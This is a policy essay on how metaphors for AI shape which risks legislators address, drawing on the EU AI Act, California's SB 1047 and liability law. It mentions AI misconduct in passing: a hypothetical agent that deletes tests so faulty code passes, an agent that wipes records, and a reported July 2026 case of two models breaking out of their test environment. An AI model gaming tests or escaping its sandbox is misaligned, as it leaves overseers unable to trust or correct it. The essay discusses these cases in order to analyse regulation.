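# How metaphors for AI shape which risks legislators act on

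## What a metaphor does in lawmaking

Legislators often describe artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something they already know how to govern. They have called it a tool, a new electricity, a weapon, a race between nations and a new kind of creature. Each of these is a metaphor, a description of one thing in terms of another, so that knowledge of the familiar thing guides thinking about the unfamiliar one. In a broad sense, the word also covers explicit analogies, such as those that begin "AI is like". AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of the literature on such comparisons, because cognitive science suggests that people process the two in similar ways.

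A metaphor compares AI to something familiar, and most familiar things already have a body of law attached. States license weapons, set safety standards for products and leave hammers alone, so a legislator who accepts a comparison also accepts, perhaps without noticing, a starting point for the remedy. How much the comparison influences legislators is an open question. It may lead them to take up one danger and neglect another, or it may only supply words for something they had decided on other grounds.

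Metaphor is one way of framing an issue. In a 1993 definition quoted on the web page *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A senator can also frame an issue without metaphor, for instance by presenting chatbots as a question of child safety.

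A statutory definition fixes which systems a law covers, but it can also contain imagery. "Frontier model", the usual name for one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, compares AI to unsettled land. Maas lists its connotations as danger, opportunity, and a wild space with little oversight. In a statute, the phrase often stands for a literal threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training or the developer's revenue. But courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "frontier AI" as engineers do. Definitions without imagery can also bias a debate. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function and policymakers by human-like performance, which might prime policymakers to think about future threats.

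### Mapping and entailment

The vocabulary for analyzing metaphors comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. Their book *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980) begins with how English speakers talk about arguments. People attack a position, defend it, gain ground, win or lose. Talking and fighting are different activities, but speakers match the parts of one with the parts of the other. The person who disagrees becomes an opponent, the opinion becomes a position to hold, and the objection becomes an attack. This set of matches is called the mapping. Lakoff and Johnson then ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats an argument as a dance, in which the partners aim for balance and grace. People there would behave differently when they disagreed, and an English speaker would hardly call it arguing.

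A mapping lets people apply conclusions about the familiar thing to the other, and these conclusions are the metaphor's entailments. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) gives the example of time as money. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable commodities, so if time is money, it follows that time is also limited and valuable, and that a person can budget, invest or waste it. People accept these conclusions without a separate argument for each. Similarly, when a speaker compares data with oil, the audience may conclude that whoever extracts data owns it.

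A metaphor always captures only part of its subject. Describing ideas as people (a brainchild, a theory in its infancy) draws attention to how ideas come into being, develop and die, but hides how they are bought and sold, which describing them as commodities emphasizes. Lakoff and Johnson conclude that "each metaphor hides more than it highlights", and that people therefore need many metaphors, some of them inconsistent, to understand any one abstract thing. The same should be true of legislators, so a senator can reasonably call AI a tool and a weapon in the same speech.

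Lakoff and Johnson supported their theory mainly with lists of everyday phrases, but people can keep using a phrase after they stop believing the thought behind it, as astronomers do when they say that the sun rises. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) reports that critics such as Raymond Gibbs and Gerard Steen thought the lists relied on intuition and called for tests on large collections of text and in experiments. Stone built a common catalogue of 49 "narrative frames" (22 main ones and 27 nested under them) from 685 metaphors in a research database and 82 earlier studies, so that scholars who find "war" or "race" in a speech mean the same thing by it. None of this work settles whether a metaphor changes how legislators vote, but it does give a clear way to describe what a given metaphor would lead people to believe if they took it seriously.

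Legal scholars add that the person who offers an analogy is often explaining and advocating at once. Crootof and Ard (2021) give the example of "driverless car" and "self-driving car" in *Structuring Techlaw*. Both terms name the same vehicle, but after a crash, "driverless" suggests that the accountable person is missing, while "self-driving" hints that the car has some agency of its own, which may draw attention away from the people who designed, made and sold it. Making Science Public's blog survey *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) offers a related interpretation, one reader's but plausible, that talk of assistants and toolboxes makes users responsible for good conduct, whereas talk of AI as a system of power implies that institutions should respond.

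How a speaker frames the choice of analogy matters too. Someone who asks whether Uber is more like a taxi service or a data company assumes that one of two existing bodies of law will do, while arguing that no available analogy fits makes it easier to propose a new statute. Crootof and Ard note that advocates choose between these framings according to the outcome they prefer.

### The internet as highway, web and space

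A generation before the debate over AI, metaphors for the internet also suggested different approaches to regulation. Rebecca Crootof, who co-wrote *Structuring Techlaw*, contrasted three of them in a passage Maas quotes. "Information superhighway" suggests speed and commerce, and implies a nationally funded infrastructure under federal regulation. "World Wide Web" suggests a common structure that grew organically from linked nodes and is presumably beyond regulation. "Cyberspace" can be read as either a new and separate frontier or one more jurisdiction with property rules and state control.

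*What Should We Call the Net?* (Lyman, 1999) traces the effects of the highway metaphor in the most detail. Vice President Al Gore took as his model the interstate highway programme, which his father had sponsored in the Senate. On that model, government provides the infrastructure (here mostly tax incentives, regulations and treaties) and private industry does the inventing. In 1993, a programme led by research and education agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, gave way to a trade policy under the Department of Commerce. Because highways carry freight, information came to be treated as a commodity, and the most prominent harm was people taking it without paying. Lyman connects this way of thinking with a 1995 Commerce Department paper, which proposed treating the transmission of a signal as a form of copying that requires payment, and with the Digital Millennium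 Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibited technologies for breaking the encryption on digital works. Unequal access got too little attention, and privacy became a trade dispute with Europe.

Crootof's contrast doesn't state the harm for the web, but it is easy to infer. If a structure grew by itself, nobody is responsible for the whole of it, and the danger that comes to mind is that an outsider will clumsily interfere with something that works. This view leads to little or no law.

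The idea of "cyberspace" as a place served opposite causes within a decade. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty there, and the lawyers Johnson and Post argued that this distinct realm needed, and could create, its own law and institutions. On this reading, its inhabitants were responsible for it, and the harm to fear was intrusion by territorial states. By 2003, Lemley's *Place and Cyberspace* described a "curious inversion": courts were now using the idea of cyberspace as a place to justify applying the traditional law of real property, which lets owners keep people out. Lemley thought the results of the place metaphor were "nothing short of disastrous" as public policy. Crootof and Ard recount that judges also stretched an old tort against interference with movable goods to cover spam and then useful programs that gather data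 from websites.

This history is evidence against a simple rule that a given metaphor produces a given law. People kept the same image but emphasized the border at first and the fence later. With AI, one therefore has to find out what a legislator inferred from the word "weapon" or "tool", not just that the legislator used it.

### Where comparisons enter, and which ones

Maas distinguishes five stages at which metaphors can affect how a society deals with a technology, the first of which is innovation. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as tools to think with, and research on human-like thinking machines suffered, though this was as much the result of an ideological campaign as of a metaphor. In contrast, the US defence research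 agency DARPA put $1 billion into "machines that think" between 1983 and 1993. The second stage is the study of a technology's effects. For example, when scholars compared software code with legal text, more lawyers began to study how code affects people.

The next stage is agenda-setting, which determines which problems reach a legislature. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines made progress by emphasizing the gruesome injuries these weapons cause. The same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots". In the policymaking stage that follows, a metaphor can suggest which policy tools to use. Officials who treat AI as a product turn to product-safety law, and may then miss dangers that arise during development, before there is a product to inspect, as well as damage to fundamental rights that does not look like harm to a consumer.

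The last of Maas's stages covers legislation and the courts. Plaintiffs who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of existing pictures. Critics of that analogy compared the systems instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If that comparison holds, training might not infringe copyright. Similarly, if a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, the chatbot's maker may get some of the protection that Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives to companies that host other people's words, but if the court decides that the output is the maker's own content, the maker is legally responsible for it.

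The examples are uneven as evidence. Maas is reviewing other people's work and reports several of the cases only as arguments others have made. The five stages are best treated as a list of places to look for a metaphor's effects.

Maas also compiled 55 analogies for AI and sorted them under five themes:

- what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien);
- how it works (an optimisation process, a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without understanding);
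- how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave);
- what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser, the new electricity);
- what it does unintentionally (a pollutant, a source of unforeseen disasters).

Each term in the list has a note on what it emphasises to policymakers. The list is broad, and some terms, such as "autonomous system", are closer to plain description than to metaphor.

### Three risks that call for different laws

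AI poses more than one risk, so a metaphor can draw legislators' attention to the wrong one. Three risks are worth distinguishing.

Misalignment is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a company tells a software agent to get a faulty program through its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Nobody wanted this or committed a crime. In a small case, someone notices and restores the tests. People fear loss of control, in which a much more capable system does something similar and nobody can correct or stop it. Crootof and Ard point out that autonomous weapons can act independently but, unlike soldiers, cannot be deterred by the threat of punishment. The same is true of a misaligned AI system, so the law has to apply to developers, and mostly beforehand, through tests before release, duties to report incidents, and a power to halt training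 or deployment.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, a criminal gang might have a model write malicious software, then use it to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The AI does what its user wants, and criminal law already covers what the culprit did. New law would mainly concern access: who may use the model, which requests the supplier must refuse, and whether a developer may publish a model for anyone to copy.

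Concentration of power is the risk that AI gives a few companies, governments or people lasting economic or political dominance. A government might use AI to read all its citizens' messages, a job that once needed many willing officials. A safety test would find no defect, because the system works as designed. The user may also be the lawful authority, in which case there would be no crime to prosecute. The relevant laws limit surveillance, regulate competition, and let courts and parliaments check the executive.

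Remedies for different risks can also conflict. Allowing only a handful of licensed firms to hold the most capable models might reduce misuse, but it would concentrate power further. Publishing the models freely spreads power more widely but also gives criminal gangs access to them. So a metaphor that focuses legislators on one risk may lead them not only to neglect another but to pass a law that makes it worse.

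### Three claims about influence

People who say that metaphors matter in politics may mean quite different things, and the differences decide what would count as evidence.

The most modest claim is that legislators who favour a certain kind of law tend to use a certain kind of image. Reading speeches and counting words is enough to establish that, but not to show that the image influenced the law. A 2014 US Supreme Court case discussed in Crootof and Ard illustrates the difficulty. The company Aereo rented out small antennas so that customers could watch broadcast television over the internet. Its lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and recorder, which was lawful. The majority of the Court compared it to cable transmission, which would infringe copyright, and the dissenters compared it to a copy shop that hands its customers a library card. Each side's analogy suited its conclusion,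 so nobody could tell from the analogies alone which came first.

A stronger claim is that metaphors direct attention, leading legislators to notice some harms, causes and remedies and overlook others. This claim would be supported if the topics of debate shifted after a new metaphor appeared and events and lobbying did not explain the shift. Experiments can also support it if people who read different metaphors, such as the standard pair of crime as a beast and crime as a virus, go on to favour different remedies.

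The strongest claim is that metaphors change what a legislature enacts, so that a different comparison, or none, would have led to a different legal text. Cohen and Blavin (2002) make this kind of claim about the internet in *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith*, arguing that its metaphors "constrained and determined" the development of its law. The most convincing evidence would be a provision that makes sense only under the comparison. Crootof and Ard have a good candidate in two naval agreements of 1930 and 1936, which equated submarines with surface warships and so forbade them to sink a merchant vessel without first securing the safety of everyone aboard. Submarines had no room to take those people on, and the rule was not followed in practice in the Second World War. The analogy is in the text of the law, but a negotiator who wanted to limit the use of submarines could have chosen it for that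 purpose.

The same doubt applies to the superhighway metaphor. Lyman thinks that the publishing and entertainment industries had "won the political battle to name this innovation". Those industries would presumably have pressed for strong copyright under any name, in which case the metaphor was partly a product of their influence. The neglect of privacy and unequal access does suggest that the metaphor affected which issues got attention. But we can't tell from Lyman's account whether Congress would have passed a different copyright act without it.

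## AI as a tool or product: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

"Tool" is one of the most common metaphors for AI, though many people who use the word would deny that they are comparing AI with anything. Researchers asked a representative sample of Americans in 2023 and 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…", and AIhub reports that "tool", "brain" and "thief" were the leading answers among more than 12,000 responses.

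A tool such as a chainsaw has a maker, a user and an intended job. With AI, the maker is the developer, the user is whoever runs the system, and the job is a task such as reading X-rays. When a chainsaw hurts someone, the usual explanation is either that it had a defect the maker should have found or warned about, or that the user was careless or malicious. Both can apply when the maker could have foreseen a common kind of misuse and guarded against it.

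People who call AI a tool often want to talk about its users, whereas the word "product" draws attention to its maker and to the moment it reaches the market, when an inspector can still stop it. Two legislators can therefore agree that AI is a mere artefact and want opposite laws. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, placed many duties on makers. That same year, opponents of California's SB 1047 started from much the same idea but argued that the law should regulate how people use a general technology and leave its makers alone.

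The words "tool" and "product" make misuse and defects easy to see. A gang that uses a chatbot to write malicious software is misusing a tool, and an X-ray reader that misses tumours is a defective product. A product lawyer would probably also call a software agent defective if it deleted the tests that its owner wanted a program to pass, and the label does no harm in a case that small.

The tool metaphor fits poorly when a capable system works towards a goal that neither its developer nor its user chose. Tests, warnings and recalls work for a chainsaw because it behaves the same way in the inspector's workshop as in the forest, and never stops its owner from switching it off or sending it back. The metaphor includes the maker's and the user's purposes but not a purpose of the tool's own, so a legislator who reasons only from it has no reason to ask whether those remedies would still work.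 The Institute for Law & AI's catalogue of analogies similarly describes "tool" as implying that AI is not a subject, which leaves questions of reliability and engineering.

### The AI Act as product-safety law

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of its vocabulary comes from the law on goods such as machinery and toys: importers and distributors, recalls and withdrawals, and the CE mark, which a provider uses to declare that a product meets EU rules.

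*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the EU AI Act's definitions, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, the intended purpose is recruitment, and that purpose decides how strictly the Act treats the software.

The European Commission's guidance describes four tiers of risk. The Act bans some practices outright, including most emotion recognition at work and certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems may be sold if they meet certain requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, and all other systems carry no duties. Officials preparing the proposal estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group. The recruitment software is high-risk because employment is one of eight sensitive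 areas listed in an annex to the Act. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk under a separate rule. The firm would have no duties under the Act if it used the same ranking technique in an app that sorts holiday photos.

The firm must then set up a risk-management system, maintain the quality of its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and write instructions for employers. It shows that it has met these requirements in a "conformity assessment", which it carries out itself in some cases and an outside body carries out in others. It registers the software in an EU database and adds the CE mark. After the sale, it must collect users' experiences and correct faults, and if it changes the software substantially, it may need a new assessment.

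Even the minor definitions in Article 3 follow this logic. "Performance" means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the term does not cover how well a system does anything else. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is slightly broader, since it includes uses that result from a system's interaction with other AI systems as well as from human behaviour.

The EU AI Act extends product law in places. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of the duties that protect fundamental rights, which partly addresses Maas's worry that product-safety rules overlook harm to those rights. Its bans also cover some uses of AI that concentrate power. They restrict live facial recognition by police in public places and predictive policing based only on profiling. Concern about product safety alone would not lead to these restrictions, because a government could want either use from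 a system that works perfectly.

The "intended purpose" provision makes full sense only if AI resembles a product. That seems to support the strong claim that metaphors change what a legislature enacts, but the EU's legal powers could also explain the provision. According to its opening recital, in the Council of the EU's text, the Act's purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market. The EU has wide powers to harmonise rules for things that people sell across its borders and much narrower powers elsewhere. Officials who wanted one AI law for 27 countries therefore had a strong reason to write product law, whatever they thought AI was like.

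Another metaphor, "intelligence", may have had more influence on the Act's scope. In *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, a piece for the European Parliament's research service, Boucher (2021) observed that the original proposal put machine learning, expert systems and statistics into a single law. These techniques have little in common except being called "intelligence". Boucher would rather discuss "biometric identification in public spaces" than "AI", and expected people would then find they disagreed less.

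In *Human like or a tool?*, Reed (2025) set out to compare the metaphors in the AI Act with those in the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and to examine how "human-like" and "tool" frames affect the treatment of accountability and liability. Reed presented the work as research in progress, with no findings yet.

### Models without an intended purpose

The scheme works less well for a chatbot like ChatGPT, which people can use to plan holidays, mark essays or rank job applicants. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that the concept of intended purpose "sits oddly" with such systems. Some providers were already trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. A provider that writes "not for recruitment" into its terms changes the intended purpose without changing the model, and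 an employer who uses the model for recruitment anyway may take on the provider's duties.

The legislators noticed the problem while they were still negotiating the Act. The 2021 proposal, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, defined an AI system as a kind of "software". The final definition describes a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" that works from "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective is quite close to what misalignment researchers worry about. But this definition only determines what the Act covers, and the duties for high-risk systems still depend on the provider's stated purpose.

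So the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, based on what a model can do instead of what it is for. *Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities counts as presenting them. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate other models as presenting systemic risks, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools.

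Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, sale or use, according to *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (Mishcon de Reya). These duties apply whether a company offers a model alone or inside a product, according to *Recital 114* (Mishcon de Reya), and providers should evaluate a model especially before it first goes on the market.

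The European Commission's *Recital 110*, which explains what systemic risk covers, includes loss of control. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one of the dangers that international efforts had identified. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and lists a model's autonomy as a factor in the risk. The recital also covers deliberate misuse, help with chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation.

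A recital guides interpretation but imposes no duty of its own. The binding definition of systemic risk does not mention control. It refers to harmful effects on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread "at scale across the value chain", a phrase from commerce. The omission matters less in practice because many large developers show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess.

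The timing of the Act's rules still draws heavily on product law. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A provider must consider risks from developing a model that it later sells, but on a plain reading the Act may not cover a model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory. That exemption makes sense for a prototype chainsaw, but it suits loss of control poorly, because a system could escape correction before anyone has bought it.

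The Commission considers that the existing definitions also cover AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running software or calling other programs. According to its guidance, agents "are not a separate category", and the rules for systems and models apply to them. The Commission describes this view as preliminary.

This is some evidence that people who use a metaphor are not bound by it. The European legislators began by treating AI as a product, found a kind of AI that did not fit, and wrote rules that depend on capability. ChatGPT's release in late 2022, midway through the negotiations, probably contributed more to this than any change of vocabulary.

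### The Digital Omnibus and the first months of enforcement

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

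The main change is a delay to the high-risk rules, most of which would have applied from August 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment software, now have until 2 December 2027, and those inside products have until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives practical reasons for the delay, namely that the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise conformity assessments were late.

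Two other changes rely on the tool metaphor even more than the original Act did. One concerns AI in products, which can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system intended solely for convenience or better performance has no safety function. Classification therefore depends more on the provider's intention than before. That is reasonable for a coffee machine that learns its owner's habits, but it helps less where the worry is that a system will do something its provider did not intend.

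The other change, prompted by a scandal over the chatbot Grok, bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably does so without reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by deliberately using a system to make such material. The ban divides blame between provider and user almost exactly as the chainsaw comparison does, and this suits the problem well because the harm comes from people who want the material and companies that don't stop them.

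The rules for general-purpose models are being enforced sooner. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models present systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Officials are therefore already enforcing the chapter that fits product law least well, while most of the conventional product-safety rules don't apply until 2027 or 2028.

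An incident that summer showed why the added chapter matters. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, broken out of their test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

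A product lawyer can still describe the break-in as a defect, and would be right to ask what OpenAI had tested. But no customer was using the models for a bad purpose, and the trouble did not begin with a sale. The models' intended purpose matters little in such a case. The useful legal powers are those to access the model and require incident reports, which the Commission has under the general-purpose rules.

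### The electric motor and SB 1047

In California, people who wanted less regulation used the same kind of comparisons. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for severe harm, The Hill reported. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as Digital Trends quoted the bill. The bill would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

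SB 1047 addressed both misuse and loss of control. The bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical or nuclear weapons made with a model's help, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included very serious harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. That last clause has no counterpart in the law of tools, which doesn't judge what a tool does as if a person had done it.

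The best-known comparison on the other side came from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu. He compared AI to an electric motor, a technology that becomes an application when someone puts it into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that safety is a property of applications. If the law held motor manufacturers responsible for every harmful use, he reasoned, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. He concluded that legislators should regulate the applications and leave the technology alone.

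The comparison with a motor is partly right. A developer often can't tell from a request whether a persuasive email is for a charity or a fraudster, just as a motor manufacturer can't tell how a motor will be used after it leaves the factory. But the comparison leaves out two things that mattered to the bill's supporters. A bomb-maker needs a great deal of knowledge that no motor supplies, and supporters feared that a future model might supply it. Also, a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps some control over every use, because it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and shut the model down. A motor manufacturer can't do any of these things, so the comparison understates the developer's control.

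The bill's supporters also compared AI companies to ordinary businesses, but they did so to argue for regulation. In an open letter of August 2024, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig complained that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers.

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His message doesn't compare AI to a motor or a tool, but its central complaint is close to Ng's. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in risky settings, helped to make critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of any large system. His argument implies that risk depends on use. It resembles the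 tiers of the AI Act, although European legislators had by then decided that tiers alone were not enough for general-purpose models.

Newsom's other main argument doesn't fit the motor comparison. The governor wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. If a small model can be dangerous in itself, the danger isn't only in the application. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and called for "severe consequences for bad actors", which concerns misuse. Newsom refers to catastrophic harm and to controlling a fast-moving technology, but doesn't specifically address a model acting against its developer's wishes, which the bill had tried to cover.

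Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even without the comparison to motors. His veto message begins its case with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A few weeks earlier he had told a software conference that the proposal could have a "chilling effect on the industry". Startups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed it fiercely, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. The distinction between technology and application gave all of them a principled way to state an objection that many had on other grounds. It may also have made a model's size look like an arbitrary basis for regulation, but we can't tell from the veto. California still used size again within a year, in SB 53, and New York did so in its RAISE Act.

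### Making AI a product in the courts

A legislature can also treat AI as a product without requiring inspections beforehand. Under product-liability law, an injured person sues the maker and has to show that a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm. In many cases, the person doesn't have to show that the maker was negligent or intended harm. Much depends on whether a court considers the software a product, because software companies have often argued that they supply a service or that a program's output is speech.

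The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products in US law. It would create a federal right to sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. A company that deploys someone else's system can take on the developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it. The bill therefore divides liability between maker and user much as product law usually does. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In the EU, a 2024 directive already counts software as a product and requires member states to adopt the new rules by 9 December 2026.

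Product liability copes with misalignment better than one might expect. If a software agent wipes a hospital's records, its owner has to prove that a safer design was available and that the failure caused the damage, but not why the agent did this. The threat of such suits gives developers a reason to look for misaligned behaviour before release. But the suits come after the harm. No company could pay for a true catastrophe, and if people have lost control of a system, a judgment against its maker will not restore it. That is the argument for imposing duties before training, as in SB 1047. Product liability hardly addresses concentration of power, since a firm that dominates a market with an excellent product has not caused the kind of injury the law requires.

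### How far the tool view holds

The best argument for calling AI a tool is that the word keeps responsibility on the companies that build and sell these systems, as the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot", has argued. On this view, people should no more accept "the AI decided" from a company than they would accept "the chainsaw decided". Boucher similarly argues that talking about "trust" in AI treats the technology as if it were a person and can "divert accountability" from those who used it when something goes wrong.

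*The Language Labyrinth* (Rehak, 2021) makes this argument more thoroughly than anything else in this literature, examining the vocabulary term by term. Engineers adjust numbers in a network until its output is satisfactory, and call this "learning". People call a robot arm's movement an "action". Rehak thinks such words are harmless among specialists but persuade officials outside the field that a system can understand a welfare claim or a court case, and that companies readily sell them such systems. Rehak concludes that today's AI systems are merely tools, though perhaps very powerful ones, and that nobody should attribute responsibility to them.

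Some of the supporting facts are out of date. Rehak wrote that the networks in common use had hundreds or thousands of artificial neurons, and that such a system could not change its programmed objectives or decide to stop. Current models are far larger and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The argument about responsibility does not depend on those facts, because a legislature can hold a company fully responsible for a system whose behaviour the company did not foresee.

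Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict that its effects will spread over decades, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the major risks. They mostly propose defences that engineers already use in other fields, such as monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system may access.

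Their view also draws attention to concentration of power, which the tool comparison alone does not. They warn that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient, so that no single failure is a disaster.

With Rishi Bommasani, they restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), after a year of very fast progress. They now stress that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence must follow. They argue that the pace at which people and organisations change will still limit AI's effects. This concedes a good deal about capability, and the argument now depends mostly on how slowly institutions adapt. That is a claim about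 economics and government, and it gives less reassurance about what a very capable system might do inside the company that built it.

By contrast, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that AI should not be classed as an instrument at all. They call the habit of fitting AI into inherited categories an "analogy trap". Like the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, they say, AI can be seen as an instrument that needs safeguards, liability rules and sector-by-sector regulation, or as an actor whose effects are neither fully predictable nor fully attributable to any one person. They object that product-style rules direct scrutiny to the point of use, after developers have made the choices that matter, and that frameworks built around known risks struggle with systems that change unpredictably. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor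 in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four. They say this is a claim about how the systems function and implies nothing about consciousness or legal personhood.

Their evidence is weaker than their diagnosis. Many of their examples of AI acting on its own are systems that screen job applicants or approve loans. A bank that lets a model approve loans is still the lender, and the AI Act's high-risk rules exist for such cases. Bender's point seems right here, and talk of a fourth actor would give the bank an excuse. The Hugging Face break-in is a much better example, because neither a customer's intention nor a stated purpose explains it.

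Separating who should answer for an AI system from what the system might do resolves much of the disagreement. Developers can remain responsible even if their systems sometimes act against everyone's wishes, and the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models already combines both concerns. The remaining dispute is whether developers will always be able to find such behaviour in testing and correct it afterwards. If they can, product law needs little more than better tests and earlier inspections. Otherwise, recalling a model would not help, and legislators would need the power to prevent it from being built.

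## AI as oil, electricity or infrastructure: data, chips and data centres

Politicians and executives have compared AI, or the data and chips that go into it, to oil, to electricity and to public works such as roads and power grids. These comparisons treat AI as an input to the whole economy, whereas calling it a tool or a product treats it as something a company sells and a customer uses. A speaker can use all three in one speech, but they lead to different laws. Oil is scarce and belongs to whoever extracts it, so governments care about who holds it and may refuse to sell it to an enemy. Electricity is useful in almost every trade, and the main risk is that too few people will use it. A road or a grid is expensive to build and hard to duplicate, so governments often help pay for it and sometimes make its owner serve everyone on fair terms.

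Misalignment has no obvious place in these metaphors, because oil and electricity can be dangerous but don't pursue goals. The metaphors do bring concentration of power to mind, since people have long fought over who controls oil fields and grids. But legislators may not see that concentration as a harm, and a senator who thinks of AI as oil may just want more of it in American hands.

### Four descriptions of data

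People usually credit "data is the new oil" to the British mathematician Clive Humby, who used the phrase in 2006. Maas discusses it in *AI is Like…* alongside descriptions of data as sunlight, as a public utility and as labour. Suppose a navigation app records where a million drivers go each day, and the company behind it wants to train a traffic model on the records. The four metaphors imply different answers about who owns the records and who would have a grievance.

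| Data as | Who owns the records | Who is wronged | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | The app company, because it extracted them | The company, if a rival copies them; the country, if a foreign power gets them | Protect property and trade secrets, limit exports |
| Sunlight | Nobody, or everybody | The public, if the company keeps them to itself | Require companies to pool and share data |
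| Public utility | Ownership matters less than stewardship; a data trust might hold them | Drivers and other users, if the steward leaks the records or refuses fair access | Fund shared institutions and regulate access |
| Labour | The drivers, whose driving produced them | The drivers, if the company takes the records without consent or pay | Give people rights to payment and a say in the terms |

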